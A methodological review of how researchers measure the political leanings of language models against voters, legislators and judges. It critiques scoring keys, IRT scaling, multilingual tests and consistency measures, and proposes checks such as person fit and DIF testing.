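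Under this rule, it matters how researchers code refusals. If they record refusals as "neutral", a chatbot that refuses everything matches every party at 50 per cent or more, and its closest party is the one that chose "neutral" most often.

The match score also depends on the formula. Smartvote (2026), the Swiss voting advice site that supplied Barmettler's questions, scores its four answers as 100, 75, 25 and 0. In its example, a voter and a candidate differ by 100, 75, 25 and 0 points on four questions.

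| Formula | Match between the same voter and candidate |
|---|---|
| Average difference (Smartvote's example) | 50% |
| Average squared difference (Barmettler's formula) | 59% |
| Straight-line distance, as a share of the largest possible | 36% |

In Barmettler's data, the choice between average and squared differences hardly changed the left-to-right pattern of each model's agreement, so rankings are safer than percentages. Even rankings can change with the method, though. *The design effects of voting advice applications* used real user answers from the Dutch site StemWijzer and found that the advice depends strongly on the spatial model used to produce it.

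A curated selection of motions can also place parties differently than the full voting record does. Louwerse and van Well (2023), in *Hoe representatief is de stemhulp die terugkijkt?*, compared all non-unanimous votes in the Dutch parliament with the votes chosen for Stemmentracker, a voting advice site based on parliamentary records. In the full record, the governing parties often vote alike. D66, then in government, regularly opposed motions that it would probably have supported in opposition. The selection contains fewer such motions, so D66 looks more like the left-wing opposition. The selection also exaggerates the gap between left and right: two right-wing parties, JA21 and BBB, agree with left-wing parties about 20 percentage points less often than in the full record.

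A chatbot that answers both sets in the same way could therefore end up at different distances from the same party. Using all motions avoids an editor's selection, but the results then also reflect the division between government and opposition.

Barmettler compared curated statements with real decisions more directly, by giving eight models 48 Swiss referenda from 2021 to 2026. A ninth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused almost all of them. On the Smartvote questionnaire, the models' agreement with parties fell from left to right, with an average rank correlation of −0.77. On the referenda the correlation was 0.34, and most models agreed most with Die Mitte. Agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 percentage points lower on the referenda than on the questionnaire, while agreement with the centre-right FDP was 6 points lower. Part of each drop comes from the referenda having two answer options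 instead of four.

Grok and Mistral voted No on nearly all of the 48 proposals, supporting only 3 and 8 respectively. Each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Left-wing parties recommend Yes more often, so voting No on most proposals makes a model look less left-wing.

The other models may instead owe their centrism to memorised referendum results. GPT-5.4 chose the winning side in 97.9 per cent of the referenda, many of which its training text probably covered. A model that always picks the winning side agrees most with the party whose recommendations win most often, and in Switzerland that tends to be a party of the centre. Barmettler is therefore wrong to argue that memorised results couldn't explain the shift to the centre because they don't determine which party a model agrees with. Alignment with the results was not significantly lower for referenda held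 after a model's release, which is some evidence against memorisation, but the two models with figures for this comparison had only eight such votes each. Looking only at referenda that Die Mitte lost would show whether the models follow the party or the result.

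## Political orientation tests and scales fitted to models alone

Unlike votes, survey answers and expert ratings, the Political Compass Test does not link a chatbot to people whose choices or positions are on record. Respondents answer each of its 62 statements with strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, and a scoring key converts their answers into coordinates without using anyone else's answers.

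### A fixed scoring key

Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, set out the key, which they took from earlier work by Motoki and colleagues (2024). Eighteen statements count towards the economic axis, 43 towards the social axis and one towards neither. Each answer earns a fixed number of points, and the coordinates are

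economic position = (sum of economic points)/8 + 0.38

social position = (sum of social points)/19.5 + 2.41

Lower numbers mean further left on the first axis and more libertarian on the second.

Suppose a statement in favour of free markets earns 6 points for "strongly agree", 4 for "agree", −1 for "disagree" and −5 for "strongly disagree" (these points are invented). A chatbot that switches from "agree" to "disagree" loses 5 points and moves 0.63 to the left. One that switches from "agree" to "strongly agree" moves 0.25 to the right. A chatbot that avoids "strongly" will therefore look more moderate than one that has the same opinions but uses the word freely.

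In an IRT model, the respondents' answers determine how much each item counts, but here the scoring key does. A statement that nearly everyone agrees with gives a scaling program almost no information, yet the key still moves nearly everyone by the same number of points. The zero point therefore needn't be near the average person. It corresponds to a sum of about −3 points on the economic axis and −47 on the social axis.

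A fixed key does have one advantage over joint scaling. Adding forty chatbots to a study can't change the position of any other respondent.

### Many tests, one direction

In the largest early study of this kind, *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 tests to 24 chatbots in December 2023 and January 2024. Each chatbot took each test ten times, for a total of 2,640 tests and 96,240 answers. He sent each statement in a new conversation, between a randomly chosen introduction and closing instruction, and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to match the reply to one of the permitted answers. If a reply matched none of them, he tried again up to ten times.

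The table gives the left-right results for five of the tests. Cohen's d is the distance between the models' average and the test's neutral value, divided by the standard deviation across models.

| Test | Neutral value | Average of the 24 models | Standard deviation across models | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Compass | 0 | −3.69 | 1.74 | −2.13 |
| Political Spectrum Quiz | 0 | −3.19 | 1.57 | −2.03 |
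| Political Coordinates Test | 0 | −11.43 | 10.68 | −1.07 |
| Eysenck Political Test | 0 | −11.68 | 7.24 | −1.61 |
| World's Smallest Political Quiz | 50 | 33.25 | 15.91 | −1.05 |

The averages are on different scales, so −11.43 on one test isn't further left than −3.69 on another. Cohen's d doesn't put them on a common political scale, because it measures the lean relative to the differences between models, not between people. A trivial lean can therefore produce a large d. If the models averaged −0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.04, for example, d would be −2.5, larger in magnitude than any value in the table.

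Rozado had no human sample, so his results are consistent with almost any distance between the chatbots and a given group of people. If voters averaged −1.5 on the economic axis of the Political Compass with a standard deviation of 3, the average chatbot would be 0.73 standard deviations to their left, but if they averaged −4 with a standard deviation of 1, it would be 0.31 standard deviations to their right.

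The agreement between tests is better evidence of the lean's direction. Badly placed zeros could explain the lean only if most of the keys erred on the same side. That isn't impossible, especially as the 11 tests aren't fully independent (four come from the website IDRlabs and two from iSideWith). But the iSideWith quizzes don't depend on a zero, because they report agreement with actual parties. The chatbots agreed more with the Democrats and Greens than with the Republicans and Libertarians, and more with Labour, the Liberal Democrats and Sinn Féin than with the Conservatives and the Democratic Unionists.

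Unlike the other tests, the Nolan Test classified most of the same chatbots as centrists. They averaged 57 on its axis for personal issues and 71 on the similar axis of the World's Smallest Political Quiz. Both tests treat 50 as neutral. Rozado calls for further work on the validity of such tests. The gap shows at least that a chatbot's distance from "neutral" depends on who wrote the statements and the scoring key.

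*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), Rozado's follow-up, converts scores from three tests to a common range and averages them. This doesn't give the scores the same meaning. The end of a test's range is the score of someone who gives the most extreme answer to every question, and such people may be rare on one test and common on another.

Rozado also measured how much scores varied when a chatbot retook a test. The median coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the average, was 8 per cent, and he argues from this that the variability of individual answers isn't too concerning. But this statistic is only informative on a scale with a meaningful zero. A chatbot whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 has a coefficient of 7.5 per cent if it averages −4 and 60 per cent if it averages −0.5, though it is equally stable in both cases. The standard deviation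 would have been more informative.

His retests also changed only the text around each statement. Levy Yeyati and colleagues reworded the statements themselves by translating them into German and back, and the economic positions of four of the five models moved right by 0.9 to 2.5 points. They collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions, so wording may not account for the whole difference, but readers would not expect shifts that large from a median of 8 per cent.

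### From a test to a bridge

A researcher who wants to compare chatbots with people can keep the test's statements and replace the key:

1. Give the statements to a representative sample of the people in question, with the same answer options that the chatbots receive. Visitors to the test's website won't do, because they chose to take it.
2. Fit a graded response or partial credit model to the people's answers alone, with one dimension for the economic statements and one for the social statements.
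3. Hold the estimated item parameters fixed and use them to place the chatbots.
4. Check, statement by statement, whether those parameters also predict the chatbots' answers.

The statements would then be bridging items, provided they work the same way for chatbots and people. A distance of 1 could mean one standard deviation of the sample, and statements that don't separate people would have little effect on the scores, however many points the test's scoring key gives them.

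An easier option is to keep the scoring key, use it to score the people too, and report the share of the sample to the left of each chatbot. This still relies on the key's weights, but it adds the missing comparison group and is a large improvement on measuring each chatbot's distance from zero.

### A scale defined by six models

Replacing the key with an IRT model doesn't help with comparisons to voters if only language models supply the answers. For *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, for example, the researchers wrote 105 statements about American economic and social policy, such as "Abortion should be illegal", and had eight experts and peers review them. They then collected answers from six models: GPT-3.5, Llama 3.2 1B, and a liberal and a conservative version of each.

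The researchers made these versions by fine-tuning existing models, which means training them further, on at most a few dozen examples. Most of the slant came from a system prompt telling the model to reflect progressive or conservative values. Each model responded to every statement 105 times in free text. Another language model, Mistral Small, then sorted the replies into four degrees of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

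The analysis has two stages. The first fits a two-parameter model to refusals:

P(refusal) = logistic(a(θ − b))

Here θ is a language model's tendency to avoid taking a stance, and models seldom refuse statements with a high b. The second stage excludes refusals and fits a generalized partial credit model to the remaining answers, with a separate θ for each language model's left-right position.

| Share of answers classed as refusals | Liberal version | Original model | Conservative version |
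|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.4% | 92.6% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.5% | 55.0% | 12.6% |

On the left-right scale, both original models fall between their liberal and conservative versions. The researchers conclude that off-the-shelf models are less ideologically biased than other studies suggest.

The refusal rates support part of this. A study that forces GPT-3.5 to choose an option records a stance the model would seldom take in free text. The two-stage design would also work with any other set of items.

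The evidence about position is much weaker. GPT-3.5 refused 92.6 per cent of the time, so it took a side on only about eight of the 105 statements in a typical run. Those eight may not be typical of the rest, and the second stage does not correct for selective refusal.

The scale has no connection to voters. Suppose that on a scale of American voters, the liberal version would be at −2, the conservative version at +1 and the original model at −0.5. The original is halfway between the other two, so it looks balanced. If the researchers had used a more extreme conservative version, at +4, the original would be halfway between the liberal version and the new midpoint, even though its answers had not changed. The paper acknowledges that its tool measures bias relative to the fine-tuned models and that the choice of these models strongly affects the outcome.

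The item parameters depend on them too. The researchers used the same psychological questionnaire, the Social and Economic Conservatism Scale, to develop the statements and to choose the fine-tuning examples. A statement will probably separate the two versions sharply if the fine-tuning covered its subject, but it may not otherwise, even if it divides American voters evenly. The two most informative statements in the second stage concern state-funded healthcare for everyone and whether the free market gives businesses enough incentive to serve the greater good, but these may not be the most informative for people.

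The parameters rest on less evidence than the number of respondents suggests. The researchers cite a rule that an IRT study needs at least five times as many respondents as items. They count 630 respondents for 105 items, but these are six models run 105 times each. The repeated runs measure how consistent those six models are and can't show how another model would respond, let alone a voter.

The first stage illustrates the problem. Four of the models hardly ever refused and two refused often, so many statements separate the two groups almost perfectly. The paper plots the discriminations on an axis that extends to 30. At a discrimination of 30, moving from 0.1 below the cutpoint to 0.1 above it raises the probability of a refusal from 5 to 95 per cent. A value that high reflects the gap between the two groups, and adding a few models with intermediate refusal rates could lower it considerably.

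The paper names DIF detection as an advantage of IRT but reports no DIF test. Such a test could have checked whether the statements work the same way for the GPT and Llama families, but even if it had found no difference, that result would have applied only to those two families. *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas* (2026) gives a reason not to extend such results to people. It had four models answer a depression questionnaire as people of different demographic groups. Some questions worked differently for simulated men and women, but the pattern differed from the one in human data.

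### One test in three languages

Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave the official English, Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass test to five models. They assigned the models no role, sent each statement separately and ran each version four times at a temperature of 0.5. Of the 3,720 answers they planned to collect, 3,711 were usable.

| Model | Economic: English | Spanish | French | Social: English | Spanish | French |
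|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.7 | −3.5 | −0.9 | −3.9 | −3.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | −5.7 | −5.7 | −6.6 | −5.3 | −6.7 | −7.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.7 | −5.8 | −7.4 | −6.1 | −6.7 | −6.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −6.3 | −6.3 | −6.0 | −6.0 | −6.4 | −6.7 |
| Mistral Large | −4.9 | −6.6 | −6.2 | −5.3 | −6.6 | −7.4 |

Almost every position is left-wing and libertarian by the test's key, in every language. The order of the models is less stable. Of the ten possible pairs among the five models, four or five change order between English and Spanish or French, depending on the axis. On the economic axis in Spanish, all the swaps involve Mistral Large, which goes from the least left-wing of the five models to the most. Some other swaps mean little because the models had nearly equal scores in English. GPT-4o and Mistral Large, for example, are only 0.06 apart on the English social axis.

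Random variation between runs doesn't explain the larger shifts. Levy Yeyati and colleagues resampled the statements to see which shifts depended on only a few of them. Every shift that held up at the 95 per cent level in this test was also more than twice its standard deviation across the four runs.

A chatbot may give different answers in Spanish and English because it responds differently in each language or because the statements themselves differ. Levy Yeyati and colleagues stress that their main comparison measures the two effects together.

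Giving the test in Spanish could change the chatbot's position, the items' cutpoints or both, and we can't tell which from the chatbot's answers alone. A statement and its translation therefore count as separate items until someone shows that they have the same parameters. Using a fixed scoring key means assuming that they do, because the key awards the same points in every language.

The parameters can differ even when a statement is translated perfectly. *The comparative meaning of political space* (Binding, Koedam and Steenbergen, 2023) distinguishes DIF caused by measurement problems from DIF caused by real differences in how an answer relates to the underlying position. For example, France and the United States have different health systems, so agreeing that government should play a larger role in healthcare may be a more left-wing position in France. A chatbot trained on French debates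 may likewise interpret the statement as one about France.

To narrow down why answers shifted between English and Spanish, Levy Yeyati and colleagues checked the official Spanish version for changes in meaning before looking at any answers. They flagged ten statements, and removing them didn't reverse any of the robust shifts.

They also replaced the official Spanish and French versions with machine translations of the English original. Twelve of the 13 robust shifts kept their direction and remained robust. The exception was Mistral Large's economic shift in Spanish, which shrank from −1.7 to −1.2. The smaller shift would still move Mistral Large well to the left, but would make it second furthest left, behind GPT-4o.

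The sizes of the shifts under the two translations correlate at 0.94 or more on both axes, but these correlations are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear. Both sets of shifts are calculated by subtracting the same English answers, so any quirk in those answers affects both. Each correlation also rests on only five models, one of which, GPT-3.5, is an outlier. Without it, the correlation between the economic shifts falls to 0.79 for Spanish and 0.85 for French.

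Rewording the statements within each language had a larger effect. GPT-3.5's 2.1-point move to the right on the economic axis in Spanish disappeared, while robust moves to the left appeared for GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5. Three models moved left in Spanish on a different test, IDRlabs' Political Coordinates, but only one of them, Mistral Large, had also done so on the official Political Compass. There is thus good evidence that positions differ between languages, but poor evidence that Spanish or French moves a given model in a particular direction.

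Other multilingual studies differ on the size of the effect. *CIVICS* (2024) found that models agreed with statements at different rates in the original language and in English translation, especially on social welfare. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also cite a study by Weeber and colleagues (2026), who put 239 statements from voting advice websites to six models in five Western European languages and found very few significant differences. Only those six of 15 models had passed a robustness test, so some of the language effects elsewhere may come from models that answer inconsistently. GPT-3.5's French answers fit that explanation, because they had the weakest correlation between the official and machine-translated versions, at 0.83. Unreliable answers could also have moved its French position towards the centre.

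Human respondents could help separate the two explanations. If people fluent in both languages answered both versions, a researcher could estimate each statement's parameters in each language and correct for the differences. The bilinguals would be bridging actors, so the method assumes that their views don't change with the language. The correction would also have to hold for chatbots, which may not react to a translation as bilingual people do.

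### When a fixed test is enough

Many purposes don't require measuring how far a model is from voters. For example, a developer may only want to know whether the latest training run has changed a model's political answers. The Political Compass can help with that using only 62 short replies per run, and anyone with access to the same model can repeat the measurement. Bernardelle and colleagues collected more than 260 million responses in their study of invented personas, and note that free-text answers would have made an experiment of that size computationally impractical.

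The tests also detect a deliberately created political lean. Rozado fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo on material from left-leaning magazines and authors, and another on right-leaning material. The tests placed the two models on the expected sides. This doesn't validate the distances between scores, but it shows that the scores depend on political leaning and not just on quirks of format.

Comparing two versions of one model also removes some of the problems with the key. A badly placed zero shifts both scores equally, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. Everything else has to stay the same, including the wording, instructions, answer options, temperature and treatment of refusals.

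The result then applies only to that protocol, and changing the language of the test can change it. On the economic axis, the OpenAI models GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 score within 0.07 points of one another in English, but in French GPT-5.2 scores 6.6 points to the left of GPT-3.5.

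## Telling a centrist model from an inconsistent one

A chatbot can score in the middle of a fixed test or a joint scale in more than one way. Suppose three chatbots answer two questions on each of four issues. The first question is about a mildly conservative proposal and the second is about a strongly conservative one, so "yes" is always the conservative answer.

| Chatbot | Taxes | Immigration | Guns | Abortion | Conservative answers |
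|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrist on every issue | yes, no | yes, no | yes, no | yes, no | 4 of 8 |
| Strong views that offset one another | no, no | yes, yes | no, no | yes, yes | 4 of 8 |
| Answers unrelated to ideology | no, yes | yes, no | yes, yes | no, no | 4 of 8 |

All three end up in the middle of the scale. But a user who asks about immigration will get a compromise from the centrist and a hard line from the chatbot with offsetting views. The third chatbot's answer may change if the question is reworded.

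### The dispute over moderate voters

Many voters also give a mix of liberal and conservative answers, and political scientists disagree about why. *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation* (Broockman, 2015) argues that an ideology score measures how consistently people take one side, not how extreme their views are. For example, a legislator who wants a small tax cut and slightly tighter border controls takes the conservative side both times and gets the most conservative score possible. A voter who wants to double taxes on the rich and deport every illegal immigrant gives one liberal and one conservative answer, so the score is moderate.

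Broockman measured views directly with seven-point questions on twelve issues. Points 3 and 5 described the typical positions of Democratic and Republican politicians, and point 4 described a policy in between, usually the status quo. Points 1, 2, 6 and 7 described policies more extreme than most politicians of either party support. On the typical issue, 18 per cent of respondents chose point 4 and about 45 per cent chose one of the four extreme points. Broockman also placed the respondents on an IRT scale using 21 yes/no questions. Those in the middle of that scale were no more likely to choose moderate policies than those at the ends.

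Careless answers could produce some of this, because a centrist who answers at random will often pick an outer point. Broockman therefore asked 515 people the same questions again two months later. Answers on the same issue correlated at 0.56 on average, and answers on different issues at 0.13. If all the answers were noisy measures of one underlying ideology, the two figures would be similar. The gap between them is good evidence that people have lasting views on particular issues that their ideology doesn't predict. It is weaker evidence that those views are as extreme as the answers suggest, because errors can still make an answer more extreme.

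Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion in *Moderates*, using yes/no answers from 285,485 survey respondents. Their mixture model treats each respondent as one of several types and estimates how likely each type is to have produced that person's answers.

| Type | Probability of a yes | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | logistic(a(θ − b)), with a separate θ for each person | 72.8% |
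| Idiosyncratic | λ, which differs between questions but is the same for everyone of this type | 20.7% |
| Inattentive | 1/2 on every question | 6.5% |

Fowler and colleagues conclude that many people with mixed answers are genuine centrists, meaning spatial respondents whose θ is near the middle. This group is smaller than the figure of 72.8 per cent suggests, because that figure also includes consistent liberals and conservatives. Among respondents near the middle of the scale, the average probability of being spatial is only a little above one half.

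They checked the classification with two questions about the minimum wage, one on abolishing it and one on raising it to $15 an hour. Spatial moderates were much more likely than other respondents to reject both, as centrists should. This is useful evidence because the two questions are about the same issue and have cutpoints on either side of its centre. But the survey was from 2010, when the federal minimum was $7.25, so someone who rejected both proposals could have wanted anything from a cut to $5 to a rise to $14.

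Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a reply also titled *Moderates*, argue that the large spatial share is an artefact of the mixture model. The spatial type can fit many patterns of answers because each person has their own θ. The idiosyncratic type has a single set of probabilities, so it can fit only one group of like-minded people. Suppose some voters are left-wing on economics and right-wing on social issues, and others are the reverse. If the idiosyncratic type fits one of these groups, the model usually classifies the other as spatial moderates.

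One test used simulated voters who answered 75 questions, five on each of 15 issues. In one group of 5,000, voters' views on different issues were unrelated. The classification model labelled 75 per cent of them as spatial and 44 per cent as moderates. In another group, a single ideology determined all views, and the model labelled only 18 per cent as moderates, although both groups held centrist views on individual issues equally often.

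Broockman and Lauderdale also simulated surveys that had the same correlations between questions as the real ones, but in which a single process generated everyone's answers. The model estimated about the same share of spatial voters in these surveys as in the real data, so its estimates can't establish how many voters belong to each type. The simulations also don't show that centrists are rare. For that claim, Broockman and Lauderdale rely on other evidence, including Broockman's seven-point questions.

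Voters' mixed answers appear to have more than one source. In *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy and Instability*, Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018) repeated graded questions and attributed about one seventh of the variation in answers to left-right ideology, three sevenths to stable views on particular issues and three sevenths to instability. Ideology's share doubles if their statistical model has a second dimension.

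The dispute isn't over. Morris (2026) reports that Blue Rose Research asked thousands of Americans to describe their ideal party and used a language model to group the descriptions. Most self-described moderates did not want a centrist party. But someone who wants a party focused on affordability may still prefer a centrist policy on guns, so these descriptions are less direct evidence than answers to graded policy questions.

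### What the variance measures

To measure how consistently language models answer political questions, Aldahoul and colleagues code each conservative answer to the 46 survey questions as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculate the variance of each respondent's answers. They treat a high variance as a sign of inconsistency. The variance averages 0.60 for models and 0.61 for strong partisans, and is about 0.79 for the median voter.

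They conclude that models are about as consistent as strongly partisan voters. This seems to conflict with their introduction, where they say most models are about as inconsistent as the median voter.

The larger problem is that variance can't measure this kind of consistency. Every answer is +1 or −1, so its square is always 1, and the variance is 1 minus the squared mean. If p is the share of conservative answers, the mean is 2p − 1 and

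variance = 1 − (2p − 1)² = 4p(1 − p)

The variance therefore depends only on how one-sided the answers are. The table converts the reported variances into approximate shares, including those for bills and court cases, where "side" means a party.

| Items | Group | Variance | Answers on the more common side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey questions | Models (average) | 0.60 | 82% |
| Survey questions | Strong partisans (average) | 0.61 | 81% |
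| Survey questions | Median voter | 0.79 | 73% |
| Bills | Models (median) | 0.66 | 79% |
| Bills | Members of Congress (median) | 0.19 | 95% |
| Court cases | Models (median) | 0.99 | 55% |
| Court cases | Justices (median) | 0.30 | 92% |

The three chatbots at the start of this section all have a variance of 1, the highest possible value, even though the centrist follows a single ideology perfectly. A low variance does not show that a model has a coherent ideology either. If 82 per cent of a model's answers are liberal, the variance is 0.60 whether it gives its conservative answers on a single issue, on the mildest conservative proposals, or at random.

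The same arithmetic undercuts Aldahoul and colleagues' suggestion, based on a fall in variance, that later training makes a model's positions more coherent. The shares of conservative answers given earlier for 2022 correspond to variances of 0.93, 0.77 and 0.99 for the base versions of Falcon, Llama and Qwen, and 0.64, 0.56 and 0.64 for the instruct versions. The variance falls only because the instruct versions give fewer conservative answers.

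### Different codings for people and models

For bills and cases, Aldahoul and colleagues code people and models differently. A legislator's vote counts as +1 if it agrees with the most common vote in their own party and −1 if it doesn't. The same rule applies to justices, using the party of the president who appointed them. A model has no party, so its vote counts as +1 if it matches the most common Republican vote and −1 if it matches the most common Democratic vote.

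The difference matters only when the parties agree. When they take opposite sides, reversing every sign leaves the variance unchanged. A legislator who joins a bipartisan majority gets +1 for voting with the party, but the coding rule is ambiguous for a model, whose vote matches both parties.

Suppose half the bills are bipartisan and a Democrat always votes with the party. The Democrat's variance is 0. If a model cast the same votes and the researcher counted the bipartisan ones as matches with Republicans, its variance would be 1.

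Including bipartisan bills also makes legislators look more partisan than they are on contested bills, where the parties disagree. A member who votes with the party on every bipartisan bill and on 90 per cent of contested ones votes with it 95 per cent of the time overall, if there are equal numbers of each. The variance of that member's votes is 0.19, the same as the reported median, but it is 0.36 on the contested bills alone. A fair comparison would use only contested items and code everyone the same way. Models would probably still split their votes more evenly than legislators and justices, but possibly because they cannot identify which side of a bill or case is liberal.

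### Why the inverse standard error adds little

For their second measure, Aldahoul and colleagues fit a two-parameter IRT model to the survey answers. They divide 1 by the standard error of each estimated position and again treat higher values as a sign of greater inconsistency. Strong partisans score about 4.5, weak partisans 5.4 and the median voter 5.6.

A higher value means a smaller standard error, so this measure counts the most precisely estimated positions as the most inconsistent. The researchers explain the order of the groups by noting that the questions provide the most information about people in the middle, where the cutpoints are densest, and the least about people at the extremes. The measure therefore mostly indicates where someone is on the scale.

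The standard error also doesn't reveal an odd pattern of answers. As in the earlier three-item example, actors with the same weighted count of yes answers get the same standard error, however unlikely their answers are. If the eight questions in the opening example have equal discriminations, all three chatbots get the same standard error.

Agreement between the two measures is therefore weak confirmation, because both tend to be high for actors near the middle. Aldahoul and colleagues also describe the models with low values as "well-located", but these models' positions have the largest standard errors.

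### Questions that can separate the three cases

A single yes/no question can't identify a centrist, as Broockman and Lauderdale point out, because it only shows which side of a cutpoint someone is on. Several questions on the same issue can, if their cutpoints are far enough apart. In the opening example, the centrist accepts the mild proposal and rejects the strong one on every issue, while the chatbot with offsetting views accepts or rejects both. Only the last chatbot rejects a mild proposal and accepts a stronger version of it. A chatbot that flips coins would do this on a quarter of issues, and would have a 10 per cent chance of never doing it across eight issues.

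The survey that Aldahoul and colleagues used has several questions on most issues, but their issue scores don't use the cutpoints in this way. Broockman's objection also applies within a single issue. Four liberal answers on healthcare show that a model always takes the liberal side, but they don't show that its positions are radical.

Scores based on so few questions can also be uneven by chance. Suppose a model has an 18 per cent chance of answering any given question conservatively. If it answers four questions on each of eight issues, there is a 73 per cent chance that it will give two or more conservative answers on at least one issue. Chance is a poor explanation for the survey results as a whole, though, because many models depart from their overall position on the same issues and in the same direction.

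**Graded options.** A question with several concrete policies lets a chatbot choose a centrist one directly. The middle option has to be a policy, as in Broockman's questions, because a chatbot may choose "neutral" to avoid taking a side. The researcher can then ask separately whether the chatbot would prefer the next policy to the left and whether it would prefer the next one to the right, and a centrist should reject both.

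**Repeated questions.** Suppose a chatbot chooses point 2 on half the issues and point 6 on the other half. These could be strong views or random picks, and one round of answers can't distinguish them. Broockman and Lauderdale recommend a model that separates the two by using repeated answers:

answer = a(θ − b) + ν + ε

Here ν is the actor's lasting departure from their ideology on that issue, and ε is the part that changes from one round to the next. The chatbot's departures belong to ν if it gives the same answers every time, and to ε if it switches between 2 and 6 on the same issue.

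*Unpredictable voters in ideal point estimation* partly solves the problem for data without repetition. It estimates a separate error variance for each legislator, which shows whose votes the scale predicts badly. However, a chatbot with strong offsetting views and one that answers at random could both get a high error variance.

People answer the second round weeks or months after the first. A chatbot at temperature 0 mostly gives the same answer when a prompt is repeated, so even a misreading of the question would look like a lasting view. The rounds should therefore vary the wording and the order of the options. Some should also reverse the question, because otherwise a habit of saying yes would affect every round in the same way and be counted in ν.

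Roll calls allow only Yea or Nay, but a researcher can write milder and stronger versions of a bill and ask the chatbot to vote on each one. For a vote on a $12 minimum wage, these might be bills for $9 and $15. Legislators voted only on the original, so the new versions can't help place the chatbot on the same scale as them, but they can show whether its vote on the original reflects a centrist view, a strong one or no stable view.

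## Testing whether a placement holds

A researcher who has a table of answers from people and chatbots can run most checks on a placement without collecting more answers. It makes sense to run those checks first and collect more answers only if the placement passes.

### Refitting with people alone

The easiest check is to estimate each item's cutpoint and discrimination from the people's answers alone, place the language models on the scale with those values fixed, and compare their positions with those from a joint fit of people and models. Aldahoul and colleagues used a people-only scale to compare base and instruct models, but fitted people and models together for their maps of Congress, the Court and voters.

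The joint and people-only fits have different units, so the researcher should compare ratios, such as how far a chatbot lies along the way from Sotomayor to Thomas. If that is 45 per cent in the joint fit and 20 per cent in the people-only fit, with standard errors of 5 points, the placement fails the test, because the chatbots' own answers helped build the scale that was supposed to measure them. The placement also fails if the order of the justices changes between the two fits.

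Agreement between the fits is weaker evidence that a placement holds when people greatly outnumber models. Forty-one models can hardly move a scale built on 60,000 respondents, so the fits will agree even if the models answer strangely.

The researcher can also test the procedure on people by leaving ten senators out when estimating the items, then placing them as if they were chatbots. If the resulting positions are far from the senators' usual ones, the items can't be used to place any newcomer. If the positions match, the procedure works for senators, and the remaining doubt is whether chatbots answer the way senators do.

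### Person fit

Two actors can have the same position and standard error even though one of them gave a very improbable set of answers. Person-fit statistics detect this. The usual one starts from the log-likelihood of an actor's answers, l, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of the answers given. It then compares l with the value expected from someone at the estimated position:

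expected l = sum of [P log P + (1 − P) log(1 − P)]

variance of l = sum of P(1 − P)[log(P/(1 − P))]²

fit = (l − expected l)/√(variance of l)

Here P is the probability of a yes to each item. In the earlier example with cutpoints at −1, 0 and +1, everyone who gave two yeses had an estimated position of 0.55. The respondent who answered yes, yes, no has a fit of 0.75. The one who answered yes, no, yes has a fit of −1.50, and the one who answered no, yes, yes, rejecting only the mildest proposal, has a fit of −3.75.

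Suppose a longer questionnaire has 46 questions, and at a chatbot's estimated position the probability of a yes is 0.8 on half of them and 0.2 on the other half. A chatbot that answered each question by coin flip would score about −5.1 on average, even though its position would look like an ordinary centrist's.

A chatbot that always picks the more probable answer would score +3.4, which is also a misfit because its answers are more regular than a person's would be. This can easily happen at temperature 0, and the program may then place the chatbot too far from the middle.

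Fixed cut-offs such as −2 are only a rough guide, because the same answers are used to estimate the position and to calculate the fit statistic. It's safer to simulate a few thousand sets of answers at the estimated position, re-estimate the position for each, and count how many simulated sets fit at least as badly as the chatbot's. The researcher should also compare the chatbot with real people near the same position. If a tenth of them fit as badly, the chatbot's poor fit is not unusual.

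### Items that work differently for chatbots

If many chatbots fit badly, the next step is to find out which items are responsible. A test for differential item functioning (DIF) can do this, but it needs anchor items, which the researcher assumes work the same way for people and chatbots.

1. Give the anchors the same cutpoint and discrimination in both groups, so that they tie the two scales together.
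2. Fit the model with shared parameters for the item under test.
3. Fit it again with a separate cutpoint and discrimination for chatbots.
4. Double the gain in log-likelihood. A value above 5.99 would arise by chance about 5 per cent of the time if the item worked the same way in both groups.

With 46 items, about two will fail by chance, so the researcher has to correct for the number of tests. Counting related models as independent respondents also makes differences look more certain than they are. An item's failure matters if letting its parameters differ between groups changes the chatbots' estimated positions on the scale.

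The choice of anchors is the weak point, because testing whether an anchor is free of DIF requires other anchors, which could have DIF themselves. Suppose a researcher scales people and chatbots separately on five items, then lines up the two scales using items 1 and 2. The chatbots' cutpoints match the people's on those two items and lie 0.5 further right on the other three. If the researcher uses items 3, 4 and 5 instead, those three match and the chatbots' cutpoints on items 1 and 2 lie 0.5 further left. Both alignments fit the same answers equally well, but the chatbots' positions differ by 0.5 between them.

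A common way to choose anchor items is to start with every item as an anchor, drop the ones that fail, and repeat. This works if most items are sound. That assumption is risky for chatbots because one feature of the prompt can affect every item at once, and a uniform shift can't be detected from the fit.

*Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (Zheng, 2026) shows how much results depend on the anchors, even in a study of people. Black Americans score higher than white Americans on a standard four-question measure of authoritarianism, yet express more egalitarian policy views. The questions ask which qualities matter more in a child, such as independence or respect for elders. A respondent could choose respect for elders because of family norms rather than a preference for hierarchy.

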